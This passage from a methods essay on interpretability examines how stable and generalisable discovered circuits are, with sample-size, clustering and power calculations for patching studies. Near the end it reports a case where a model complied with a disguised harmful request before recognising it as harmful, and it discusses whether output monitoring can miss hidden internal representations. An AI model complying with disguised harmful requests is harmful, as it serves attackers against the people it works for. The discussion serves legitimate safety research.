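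Protecting a circuit against more edits requires deleting more examples in each run. With the threshold at 0.95, protection against 59 edits (r = 59) requires deleting about 99% of them. If a class has 50 photographs, an average of half a photograph remains per run, and the circuits' accuracy falls. With 1,000 photographs, about ten remain, and the certified circuits outperformed the ordinary ones on all five test image sets. In GPT-2 small, circuits certified against 59 edits did at least as well as circuits from EAP-IG on three language tasks, including indirect object identification and greater-than.

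The 59 new prompts can be anything, so the guarantee is strong when only a few examples are odd. It doesn't cover a new template, because that would change every prompt in the dataset.

### Results on ordinary and unusual photographs

Anani and colleagues tested a circuit by setting all other channels to zero and measuring how often the network still classified photographs of a given class correctly. They tried circuits of different sizes and reported the size with the highest accuracy.

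They used ordinary ImageNet photographs and four shifted sets. OOD-CV shows familiar objects in unusual surroundings, and the images from ImageNet-C are blurred. The other two sets come from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). ImageNet-A consists of clear photographs that an earlier network, ResNet-50, gets wrong. ImageNet-O shows things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that ResNet-50 confidently puts in one. The table gives the results for circuits chosen by relevance.

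| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Reduction in circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 52% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 33% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 15% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 41% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 41% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuit has about 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary one. The accuracy in this row is probably somewhat inflated, because it was measured on the same photographs that Anani and colleagues used to find the circuits. The other rows don't have this problem.

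The gain depends heavily on the network and on how researchers score the channels. When Anani and colleagues scored channels by their average activation, certification raised ImageNet accuracy only from 80% to 82%. When they ranked the channels by activation within each image and combined the rankings, accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points on every image set. The large improvements therefore apply to relevance scores in convolutional networks, and one shouldn't expect them in a video transformer like ViViT.

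Anani and colleagues tested whether repeating the search 1,000 times improves a circuit simply by averaging out noise. Using the same runs, they kept every channel chosen more than half the time. The resulting circuit did better than one from a single search but clearly worse than one built with the 95% threshold, so leaving out channels that the runs chose inconsistently seems to help.

They argue that these channels tend to respond to spurious cues. For the class "digital watch", the dropped channels include some that respond to hands and wrists. Some photographs show a watch on somebody's arm and others show one lying on a table, so when the random deletions remove most of the photographs with arms, the search no longer picks those channels.

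### A cue that appears in nearly every photograph

The vote can exclude the wrist because only some of the photographs show one. A background that appears with the object in almost every photograph would get many votes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that image classifiers associate snow with shovels, wood with nails and dumpsters with garbage trucks, because these pairs often appear together.

Suppose a researcher has 50 photographs of shovels, and one channel responds only to snow. Assume the ordinary search picks this channel whenever more than half of the remaining photographs show snow. With the default settings, the results of the vote are as follows.

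| Photographs with snow | How often the channel is chosen | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50 | 0.7% | Reject |
| 25 of 50 | 44% | Abstain |
| 30 of 50 | 84% | Abstain |
| 35 of 50 | 98.5% | Keep |
| 48 of 50 | Over 99.99% | Keep |

The method removes the snow channel when about half of the photographs show snow, but keeps it as part of the shovel circuit when 35 out of 50 do. The one-half rule is invented, and a stricter rule would require more snowy photographs to keep the channel. But no rule based only on photographs of shovels could remove a cue that appears in them as often as the shovel itself.

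The vote would treat real parts of a shovel the same way, abstaining on a channel that responds to handles if the handle is visible in only 30 of the photographs. It separates common features from less common ones, so it does not filter out systematic confounds, which are common by definition. For example, the prompt-template features that Li and Subramani found recurred across examples, but the model could do the task without them.

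A better comparison can remove the effect of a background that appears in every example, which a vote can't do. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looks for class circuits in vision transformers by cutting the object out of each photograph, filling in the hole, and using the result as the corrupted input. Most of the background stays in place. A channel that responds only to snow should then have nearly the same activity in both runs, so patching it should make little difference, even if every photograph shows snow. As with other edited images, the originals should go through the same editing tool.

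### A circuit that outperforms its network

The certified circuit scores 94% on ImageNet-A, while the full network scores 7%. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuit has captured features of the class that still identify it in unusual photographs.

The network scores low partly because of how Hendrycks and colleagues built the set. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and removed every one that ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They eventually chose 80 by hand from the remaining 8,925. ResNet-101 is closely related to ResNet-50, so it fails on most of the same pictures.

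But a circuit is supposed to explain what the network does, and on these photographs the network gives the wrong answer. A faithful circuit would also score about 7%. We could still learn from the 94% score that the network contains enough evidence for the right class but that other channels outweigh it. However, the circuit is not a good explanation of the network's actual answers.

The comparison also gives the circuit a large advantage. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on photographs of that class, such as the dragonfly circuit on photographs of dragonflies. Choosing the circuit therefore already uses the right answer, whereas the full network has to select it from many classes. If the circuit leaves out channels that support other classes, its score will rise even if it is no better at recognising dragonflies. A circuit that classified every picture as a dragonfly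 would score 100% on this test.

In an appendix to the February 2026 version, Anani and colleagues ran each circuit on photographs from other classes and measured how often the network still classified them correctly. The later version leaves this test out.

| Channels left active | Accuracy on the circuit's own class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 81% | 83% |
| Ordinary circuit, by relevance | 86% | 67% |
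| Certified circuit, by relevance | 96% | 1% |
| Certified circuit, by activation | 84% | 65% |
| Certified circuit, by rank | 83% | 79% |

(The figures for the circuit's own class differ slightly from those in the later version.)

They interpret the 1% as a sign of success, because a circuit for dragonflies shouldn't be able to recognise anything else. That would be right if the circuit gave some other wrong answer when shown a teapot, but a circuit that calls the teapot a dragonfly would also score near zero. They don't report how often each circuit assigns its own class to pictures of other things, which would distinguish the two cases.

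Two results suggest that the bias is real. First, the certified circuit with by far the highest accuracy on its own class is also the one whose accuracy on other classes collapses. Second, none of the 1,000 classes is correct for the pictures in ImageNet-O, so "accuracy" there presumably means agreement with the class that ResNet-50 had wrongly chosen. If so, the certified circuits gave this wrong answer for 98% of the pictures, compared with 81% for the full network. Hendrycks and colleagues selected these pictures because they fool a classifier, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs could be much lower.

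A fairer test would run every circuit on every photograph, without using the label to choose the circuit, and count false alarms as well as hits. Until somebody does this, the accuracy figures are weak evidence that dropping unstable channels gives a better account of how the network recognises a class.

### Consensus across pruning thresholds

The comparisons so far varied the examples but kept the researcher's settings fixed. One important setting is the pruning threshold, which determines how many components and edges stay in the circuit. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies several thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive all of them.

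The method starts from an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly a model's internal features influence one another and the answer on one particular prompt. For each edge, Parekh calculates the stability score

s(e) = number of settings in which edge e survives / total number of settings

Edges with a score of 1 form the core, those from 0.5 up to 1 are contingent, and those below 0.5 count as noise.

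If each setting is stricter than the one before, any edge that survives the strictest setting survives the others too, so the consensus is identical to the smallest circuit and the other settings add nothing. Parekh avoids this by crossing two thresholds, one for features and one for edges. For example, one setting keeps few features but most edges between them, while another keeps more features but fewer edges. For Gemma 2 2B, the consensus matched one of the original circuits on all 50 prompts with three settings of increasing strictness, but on only eight of them with nine crossed settings.

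With the nine crossed settings, the core retained 81% of the total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. It was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least one setting. In a later version of *CIRCUS*, the core was 28 times smaller than that set and retained 86% of the influence.

Influence is an estimate, so Parekh also patched the core's features with their values from a prompt with a different answer. Over 20 prompts, this moved the output towards the other answer by an average of 19.4 logits, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for all the features that had survived in at least one setting. The core matters, but so do the features outside it. In another analysis, contingent edges carried 45% of the total influence. An edge's stability score was also only weakly correlated with the effect of removing the edge (a rank correlation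 of 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match).

Keeping only the edges that survive every variation can therefore discard edges that the behaviour needs. The word-frequency circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues are a stronger example. The edges common to all of them worked hundreds to thousands of times better than random sets of the same size, but in Pythia-1.4B they fell far short of the full circuits. When a model has two interchangeable routes and each search keeps only one, the edges common to every search may include neither route.

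A CIRCUS circuit also comes from a single prompt. If the prompt has an unusual feature that strongly affects the answer, the edges that carry that feature may stay in the circuit at every threshold. The stability score therefore provides no evidence about other prompts.

### When analysts choose different settings

Thresholds are one of many choices researchers make. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much a conclusion changes when researchers use different but defensible settings. The motivation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write an incompatible one.

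Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, including the discovery method, how components were disabled, the measure, the threshold and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the early, middle or late layers were mainly responsible for the behaviour and how widely it was distributed.

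Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was that the behaviour is widely distributed in the early layers (41.1% of circuits), followed by the claim that it depends on a few components in the late layers (28.5%). These claims are incompatible, although they describe the same model doing the same task, the one interpretability researchers know best.

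Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers in each claim, the claim still changed in 27.1% of comparisons. The figure was 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the searches do find some consistent structure. Within each size up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of comparisons gave different claims. The overall rate is lower because all circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same claim, but circuits that large are hardly the compact explanations researchers hope for.

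Mahale argues that these different circuits do not do the same work. Any two circuits agreed on about 60% of the prompts, counting shared successes and shared failures, but that is almost exactly the agreement expected by chance given how often each circuit was right. The chance-corrected agreement was 0.015, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

This argument is less convincing than it looks, because many of the circuits barely work. A third of them had only ten edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, on a task where guessing between the two names would get 50%. Two circuits that choose between the names at random will agree only by chance, so their disagreement isn't evidence that the model has two different mechanisms. At the largest sizes, accuracy reached 95% and the circuits agreed on 92% of prompts. Discarding the circuits that can't do the task before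 comparing the rest would probably reduce the disagreement about the layers, although Mahale doesn't report that comparison.

Mahale's results also suggest that a guarantee against changes to the dataset may address only a small part of the problem. Holding the random sample of prompts constant lowered the rate of disagreement from 73.2% to 73.1%, whereas holding the measure constant lowered it to 59.4%. A new sample from the same templates is a mild change, and claims about whole groups of layers are too coarse to be affected by the loss of a few edges, but the choice of measure still mattered far more than the choice of prompts. Anani and colleagues' guarantee applies to a circuit found with one particular way of scoring channels. On ImageNet, their most accurate certified circuits contained 34% of the channels when they scored by relevance and 50% when they scored by activation.

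## How many pairs and how many independent scenes

The number of inputs researchers need depends on what they want to claim, how much a component's effect varies from input to input, and how precise the result has to be. It also depends on where the inputs come from, because a hundred clips of one bowling lane contain much less information about bowling than a hundred clips of different lanes.

### From variation to a number of pairs

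One pair gives no estimate of how much the effect varies, because the formula for the standard deviation divides by n − 1, which is zero when there is only one pair. Two pairs make the calculation possible, but the result is usually too imprecise to be much use. If the two effects are 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.5, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 1.77. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true average 95% of the time.) With ten pairs and the same standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.40 to 0.60.

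From a few dozen pairs upwards, the interval is roughly the mean plus or minus 1.96 × σ/√n. If a researcher wants to know the average effect to within a fraction p of its size, this gives

n = (1.96 × ratio / p)²

where the ratio is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean: about 0.5 with exact patching and often above 1 with gradient estimates, as Méloux and colleagues found. For a precision of plus or minus 10%, a ratio of 0.5 requires about 96 pairs and a ratio of 1 about 384. Other claims need far fewer pairs or far more.

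| What the researcher wants to do | Pairs at a ratio of 0.5 | Pairs at a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Have an 80% chance of detecting that the average effect isn't zero | 5 | 10 |
| Measure the average effect to within 20% | 24 | 96 |
| Measure it to within 10% | 96 | 384 |
| Measure it to within 5% | 384 | 1,537 |
| Rank the component correctly against one whose effect is 2% larger, 95% of the time | 3,400 | 13,500 |

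(The first row assumes that the effects follow a bell curve, and the last that the errors of the two components are independent.)

Gradient estimates may therefore need about four times as many pairs as exact patching. This hardly matters for sentences, because a program can generate them and the estimates take little compute. Exact patching is better for bowling clips, because patching each of ViViT's 24 blocks on 96 pairs takes 2,304 patched runs, which is much easier than filming another 288 matched pairs. Extra pairs also don't correct a gradient estimate that is consistently too high or too low.

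### Thirty successes and no failures

A component's average effect can be estimated precisely even if the component does nothing on some inputs. Supporting the claim that it works on nearly every lane requires counting the lanes where it fails.

Suppose patching succeeds on all 30 lanes tested. If it failed on a fraction f of all lanes, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − f)³⁰. This chance drops to 5% when f is 0.095, so the result is still compatible with failure on almost 10% of lanes. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates this upper limit on f as 3/n after n successes without a failure. One success gives a limit of 95%, and it takes 59 to lower the limit to 5% and 299 to lower it to 1%.

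Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%. Kaur also says testers must define what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response, has run one trial, because the prompts depend on one another.

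### Why 200 pairs can count as 19

Clips from one lane depend on one another too. They share the lighting, the floor and usually the camera position, so if the scene inflates a component's effect in one clip, it probably does so in the others. The standard correction divides the number of pairs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per lane. The within-lane correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between lanes. It is 0 if pairs from the same lane are no more alike than pairs from different lanes, and 1 if all pairs from the same lane give the same result. Survey researchers have used this correction for decades, and Kaur recommends it for AI benchmarks, whose prompts often come from a few templates.

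With 200 pairs from 10 lanes and a within-lane correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 pairs carry about as much information as 200/10.5 ≈ 19 independent pairs. More filming on the same lanes would add almost nothing, because the effective number of pairs cannot exceed the number of lanes divided by the correlation, which is 10/0.5 = 20. Forty pairs from 20 lanes would be equivalent to about 27 independent pairs.

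| Pairs per lane | Lanes needed for 96 effective pairs | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 |
| 4 | 60 | 240 |
| 20 | 51 | 1,020 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) works out the extreme case where all observations come from one cluster. Past a certain target, no number of observations is enough. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million pairs from one lane give only as much information as two pairs from different lanes. A researcher who sampled only that lane wouldn't know this, because one lane can't show how much lanes differ.

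The correlation of 0.5 is an invented value, and no study has measured the real one for circuits in video models. Correlations measured elsewhere vary a lot. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 responses to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 responses gave as much information as 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors (the typical error of an average) with and without a correction for clusters of related questions. The corrected error was three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and almost twice as large on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Researchers therefore have to estimate the correlation from their own data.

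Pairing clips in every possible way adds little independent evidence. Twenty strikes and twenty gutter balls can form 400 pairs, but there are only 40 clips, and each appears in 20 pairs. The lanes may not be independent either, for example if one bowler appears on several of them.

### Sample sizes in recent studies

Studies of language models now use hundreds or thousands of inputs.

| Study | Inputs used to find circuits | Inputs used to test them |
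|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | 1,000 per task | 200 per task |
| Rai and colleagues | 600 per variant | 200 per variant |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | 1,050 per frequency band, in each of three draws | 225 per band and draw |
| Anani and colleagues, language | 100 per task | 100 ordinary and 100 unusual prompts per task |
| Anani and colleagues, photographs | 50 per class | The same 50, plus four sets of unusual images |

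Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 sentences and compared the circuits they found on each.

When the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 1, 1,000 independent inputs give the average effect to within about 6%, and 50 give it to within 28%. But sentences from the same template are not independent. Wang and colleagues generated their 100,000 indirect object sentences from only 15 templates. If results within a template had a correlation of only 0.1, all 100,000 sentences would estimate the average about as precisely as 150 independent ones.

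The correction applies when the templates are meant to represent all the ways of phrasing the task. Someone who only wants to describe the model's behaviour on those 15 templates needs no others, and 100,000 sentences are plenty. Similarly, 600 prompts per variant can give precise results for each variant tested but little information about others.

### New inputs and reruns on old ones

A large number in a methods section sometimes refers to repeated analyses of the same data. Méloux and colleagues drew their 100 bootstrap datasets from one original dataset. Anani and colleagues made 1,000 random deletions, each starting from the same 50 photographs. They process each photograph once and reuse its scores, so finding a circuit with 1,000 deletions takes only 2.4 times as long as with none.

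More reruns let the researcher estimate the procedure's outcome on this dataset more accurately. For thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, Anani and colleagues calculate that 53 to 154 deletions would be enough to certify a channel that every run chose. They also repeated everything with 40 random seeds, and the circuits for a class had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. This is good evidence that 1,000 deletions are enough, but it is not evidence about what would happen with 50 other photographs.

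Repeating a measurement reduces only the variance that comes from the measurement itself. In an example by Miller, asking a model each question many times can remove at most two-thirds of the variance in its average score, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Patching normally gives the same result every time it is run on the same pair, so repeating it doesn't reduce the variance at all.

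A bootstrap is still useful for estimating how much a circuit would change with a new sample of the same kind. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 resamples and a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues want broader discussion before this becomes a standard, and they acknowledge that the index counts minor edges as much as important ones. A circuit that falls short can still be worth reporting, with a warning about its stability.

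Large circuits can also pass the guideline by chance, since two random circuits that each keep 90% of a model's components have an expected index of about 0.82. A circuit from a single pair passes with a perfect index, because every resample of a one-pair dataset is the same pair. The guideline makes sense only for a dataset with enough independent scenes, and the bootstrap should then redraw whole lanes or templates instead of single clips or sentences. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) describes how ignoring such groups makes standard errors too small, which produces too many false positives.

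### What a negative result can miss

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and they call the smallest effect that reaches it the minimum detectable effect. With the usual 5% limit on false positives, it is about 2.8 times the standard error. The corresponding number of independent pairs is

n = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

where δ is the effect to be detected. Halving δ therefore takes four times as many pairs.

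The word-frequency study is a good example because its main result is negative. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable sign that circuits work better on the frequency band they came from. Their test had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It would have missed an advantage half that size about 70% of the time. So the study is good evidence against a large advantage but can't rule out one of half a percentage point.

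An experiment can detect effects smaller than its minimum detectable effect, but less reliably. The minimum detectable effect is not a cut-off for significance, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out. An observed difference needs to be only about twice the standard error to count as significant.

Clustering also reduces statistical power. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models' internal activity, reports a minimum detectable effect of 0.335 standard deviations but acknowledges that the real figure is materially larger, because its 195 data points came from only 75 prompts. If data points from the same prompt were perfectly correlated, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.54.

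To show that a scene has no important effect, a researcher has to declare a negligible range beforehand and find that the whole confidence interval lies within it. A non-significant placebo result is not enough, because it may only mean that there were too few placebo pairs. Meeting this standard can take a lot of data. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) compared two training methods, with two runs of each, and could not establish that they performed equally well to within 0.01. An 80% chance of establishing this would take 12 runs of each method if the two were exactly equal, and about 42 if they really differed by the observed 0.0056.

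### Choosing among thousands of components

These calculations are for one component chosen in advance, but a circuit search tests many. Li and Subramani searched over sets of between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, or up to 350,208 neurons. If none of those 350,208 neurons mattered, testing each one with a 5% false-positive rate would still select about 17,500.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of components. Anani and colleagues applied it to 3,840 channels. For patching, the correction roughly doubles the number of pairs needed to test 24 blocks and quadruples the number needed to test the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

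Choosing the block with the largest estimated effect tends to exaggerate that effect, and a correction doesn't fix this. Suppose all 24 blocks have a true effect of 0.20 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be about 0.39 on average. On new lanes, that block's estimate will average 0.20. The researcher might mistake the drop for a failure to generalise, although the block works equally well on both sets of lanes.

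Researchers therefore need test scenes that were not used to choose the component, the threshold or the measure. In the word-frequency study, Bayat Makou and colleagues set the pruning threshold using only the control condition and kept separate sequences for the final test. The split has to keep all clips from a scene in the same half. If clips from one lane end up in both halves, a component that responds to that lane will pass the test.

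### More pairs with the same confound

You can't detect a systematic confound with any of these formulas. In the earlier example, where the strikes were televised and the gutter balls were filmed on a phone, only 0.1 of the average effect of 0.4 came from the outcome. If the per-pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the sample mean is exactly 0.4, the 95% intervals are as follows.

| Independent pairs | 95% interval | Includes the true outcome effect of 0.1? |
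|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 to 0.76 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.30 to 0.50 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.39 to 0.41 | No |

Extra pairs make the researcher more certain of the wrong answer. Filming on a thousand lanes wouldn't help either if all the strikes still came from television.

Removing a confound can be worth losing most of the data. Rare words tend to be longer than common ones and are more often capitalised, so Bayat Makou and colleagues used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across the frequency bands. They started with 26,863 words and kept 2,812 for the main analysis. They had to analyse the rarest band separately because only 97 of its words were lowercase.

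### A design for the strike and the gutter ball

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one of ViViT's MLP blocks carries information about the outcome of a bowling throw. The researcher might claim that copying the block's activity from a video of a strike into the model's run on a gutter ball raises the outcome readout, a probe's estimate of the probability of a strike, by at least 0.10 more than copying it from another gutter ball. The claim would apply to ordinary bowling lanes filmed from behind the bowler.

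The design uses 90 lanes, each in a different bowling centre. On each lane, four bowlers each throw a strike, a gutter ball, and a ball that stays on the lane but leaves most of the pins standing. The same camera films all three of a bowler's throws, so neither the bowler nor the equipment indicates the outcome.

| Lanes | Clips | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | Train the outcome readout |
| 40 | 480 | Patch all 24 blocks and choose one MLP block |
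| 30 | 360 | Test the chosen block once |

Before patching anything, the researcher checks that the readout distinguishes strikes from other throws on the 40 discovery lanes. If it doesn't, the experiment stops, because there is no outcome signal to measure.

Each gutter ball then serves as a recipient for four donors:

- another bowler's strike on the same lane
- that bowler's gutter ball, as a placebo
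- that bowler's ball that left most of the pins standing
- a gutter ball from a different lane, to measure the effect of the scene

The main result is the readout with the strike donor minus the readout with the placebo donor. Each lane has four such differences. The researcher averages them and treats each lane's average as one data point, which accounts for the clustering within lanes.

The number of lanes is based on two assumptions, that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and that their within-lane correlation is 0.5. The 160 differences from the discovery lanes then carry as much information as 64 independent ones. This gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.10, even after correcting for testing 24 blocks. The search takes 15,360 patched runs, fewer than it takes to patch every edge in GPT-2 small exactly for a single pair. Both assumed values should be estimated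 from a pilot on about ten lanes. Miller advises sampling whole clusters for this purpose, which here means using every clip from each pilot lane.

On the 30 held-out lanes, the 95% interval would extend about 0.06 to either side of the average. The researcher writes down in advance how to interpret it:

- An average of 0.20, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.26, supports the claim.
- An average of 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, refutes it, because the whole interval is below 0.10.
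- An average of 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.18, leaves the question open. The remedy is more lanes, since more clips from these 30 would barely narrow the interval.

The researcher can also use the balls that left most of the pins standing to refute the claim. If they raise the readout about as much as strikes do, the block probably responds to the ball's path and not to the outcome. The researcher can reject the outcome claim if the whole interval for the difference between these two donors is below 0.10, the same limit as before.

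Claiming that this block matters more than others also requires a comparison on the held-out lanes. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of components. The equivalent here is an MLP block picked at random from the other 11.

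## What one pair can establish

The bowling design needs 90 lanes because its claim covers ordinary bowling lanes in general. Narrower claims need much less evidence. A researcher with a single pair could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Bowling example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect: this component affected this output on this input | Copying one MLP block's output from the strike run changed the gutter run's final activity | One patch |
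| Existence: the model contains a mechanism of this kind | Some block in ViViT carries the outcome of a throw | One clear instance, with controls that rule out other descriptions of it |
| Typicality: the model usually performs the task this way | The block carries the outcome on most lanes | A sample of independent scenes and a test on new ones |
| Other models: they have the mechanism too | Other video transformers carry the outcome in a similar way | The same test on several models |

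An effect claim is the safest because no finding on other inputs can overturn it. But it must include the donor, the recipient, the direction of patching and the measure, since changing any of these can change the result.

An existence claim also needs only one instance, but the instance has to fit the description. Checking whether it does usually takes more inputs, which serve as controls rather than as a sample.

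People have trouble establishing whether a finding is typical. Before building their teaching tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students read a language model's intermediate predictions. Nine of the ten who completed it found signs of potentially interesting behaviour on their own prompts. They wrote single prompts without much trouble, but struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion.

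A pair of inputs doesn't have to be typical to support a claim about other models. Running the same two clips through ten video transformers would show whether all ten respond alike to this pair, even if no other lane had ever been filmed. But models can differ on a task they all perform, as Franco and colleagues found for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

### The existence-proof argument

Chereddy accepts that the bowling circuit may not generalise, but argues that one demonstrated case of "hidden cognition" is enough to question the safety of deployed AI systems. On this view, the pair shows that a model can hold internal representations that monitoring its outputs would not reveal.

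The form of the argument is sound. One counterexample, typical or not, is enough to refute the claim that a classifier represents nothing beyond its labels. But somebody still has to check that the example is a case the claim covers, and that the classifier really represents the extra information rather than only appearing to.

The bowling pair proves that two internal states differ, but not that the difference represents the outcome. In *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why the label on an internal feature holds only relative to the inputs researchers compared. If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, a feature that picks them out could represent honesty or formality. A single pair is the extreme case because every difference between the two clips perfectly matches the outcome, so the labels "strike",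 "brighter lane" and "taller bowler" would fit the data equally well.

If the blocks respond to background textures, the pair is not an example of an outcome representation, so the claim that such a representation exists fails along with the general claim. Chereddy treats the circuit's possible reliance on these textures only as a limit on how far the finding generalises.

The pair supports the weaker claim that a model can give two clips the same label while its internal states differ, but two strikes on different lanes would show this just as well.

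The model's output also differs between the clips. The logit for "throwing ball" is 9.0 for the strike and 6.4 for the gutter ball. The top five labels include "high kick" and "dancing ballet" for the strike, and "headbutting" for the gutter ball. Anyone who monitored all 400 logits instead of only the top label would notice that the model had processed the clips differently. We don't know whether the logits reveal the outcome, for the same reason that we don't know whether the internal activity does.

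A better test of hidden knowledge would train one probe on the logits and another on the internal activity, then compare them on new lanes. ViViT computes its 400 logits from 768 numbers, so the internal activity can contain information that the logits leave out. If the probe on internal activity predicted strikes more accurately, that would be evidence that it contains such information about the outcome. Patching could then test whether the model uses it. This would still take much less work than establishing typicality, since the representation would exist even if it worked only on lanes with dark floors.

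### Explaining a single failure

Sometimes the goal is to explain a model's behaviour on a single input. If a model helps with a harmful request it should have refused, investigators first want to know what happened in that run. How often it happens is a separate question, just as an inquiry into one plane crash doesn't have to explain other crashes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes several such cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. In one, a user had disguised a harmful request. The model did not internally represent the request as harmful until it had begun to comply, and then it had difficulty stopping. Lindsey and colleagues point out that such attacks are diverse and that the mechanisms behind one may not apply to others. In another case, the model gave a wrong answer when asked to name a paper by a particular author,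 apparently because it recognised the author's name and wrongly treated this as a sign that it could answer.

Joshi and colleagues classify questions about a single run as counterfactual: would the output for this input have been different if this activity had been different? They argue that patching alone can't answer such questions, because one must also infer the background factors behind the run and hold them fixed.

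Working out what a network would have done if one of its internal numbers had been different does not seem to require extra assumptions. The weights and the input determine the whole run, apart from any random choice of words, which a researcher can also hold fixed. Rerunning the input with one activation changed therefore gives the exact answer. Extra assumptions matter when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. The researcher then has to show that the changed numbers amount to recognising harm.

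Fixing the failure usually requires a more general claim. If a company disables the component responsible for one bad answer, the change applies to every later input, so the company also needs to know what the component does on those inputs.

### Attribution graphs for single prompts

Lindsey and colleagues based their case studies on attribution graphs, which Parekh also used. Each graph maps how features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks that expresses the computation in terms of features, many of which people can interpret. The graph takes the attention patterns from its prompt as given and adds a correction for the substitute's errors on that prompt. The attention patterns and the correction differ from prompt to prompt, so each graph applies only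 to its own prompt.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggests that the model first activates features for Texas and then combines them with features for capitals, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test this in the model itself, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento".

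Lindsey and colleagues also call their case studies existence proofs, and this one is much stronger than the bowling study. Changing the intermediate step should produce a particular new answer, which a patch that merely disturbed the model would be unlikely to produce. They had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. One weakness is that they typically tried the intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect.

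"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it describes the published cases as a biased sample. The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but cannot guarantee it. In their study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. The model may not plan rhymes in the other half, or the replacement model used to analyse it may lack the features that would reveal the plan.

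The second possibility makes graphs hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the substitute grew larger. Two graphs can therefore have different features but describe the same mechanism, which is why Lindsey and colleagues treat the generalisation they find as a lower bound. Ameisen and colleagues hope eventually to find circuits valid for all inputs, but say that their own work offers only a "locally valid attribution graph".

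### Comparing graphs across prompts

Later studies have compared or combined graphs from different prompts. For each of 97 entities, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used five differently worded prompts that called for the same answer. The graphs for an entity shared more features than expected by chance in all four subject areas. But overlap above chance is easy to get here, because the graphs could share features that simply promote the answer word.

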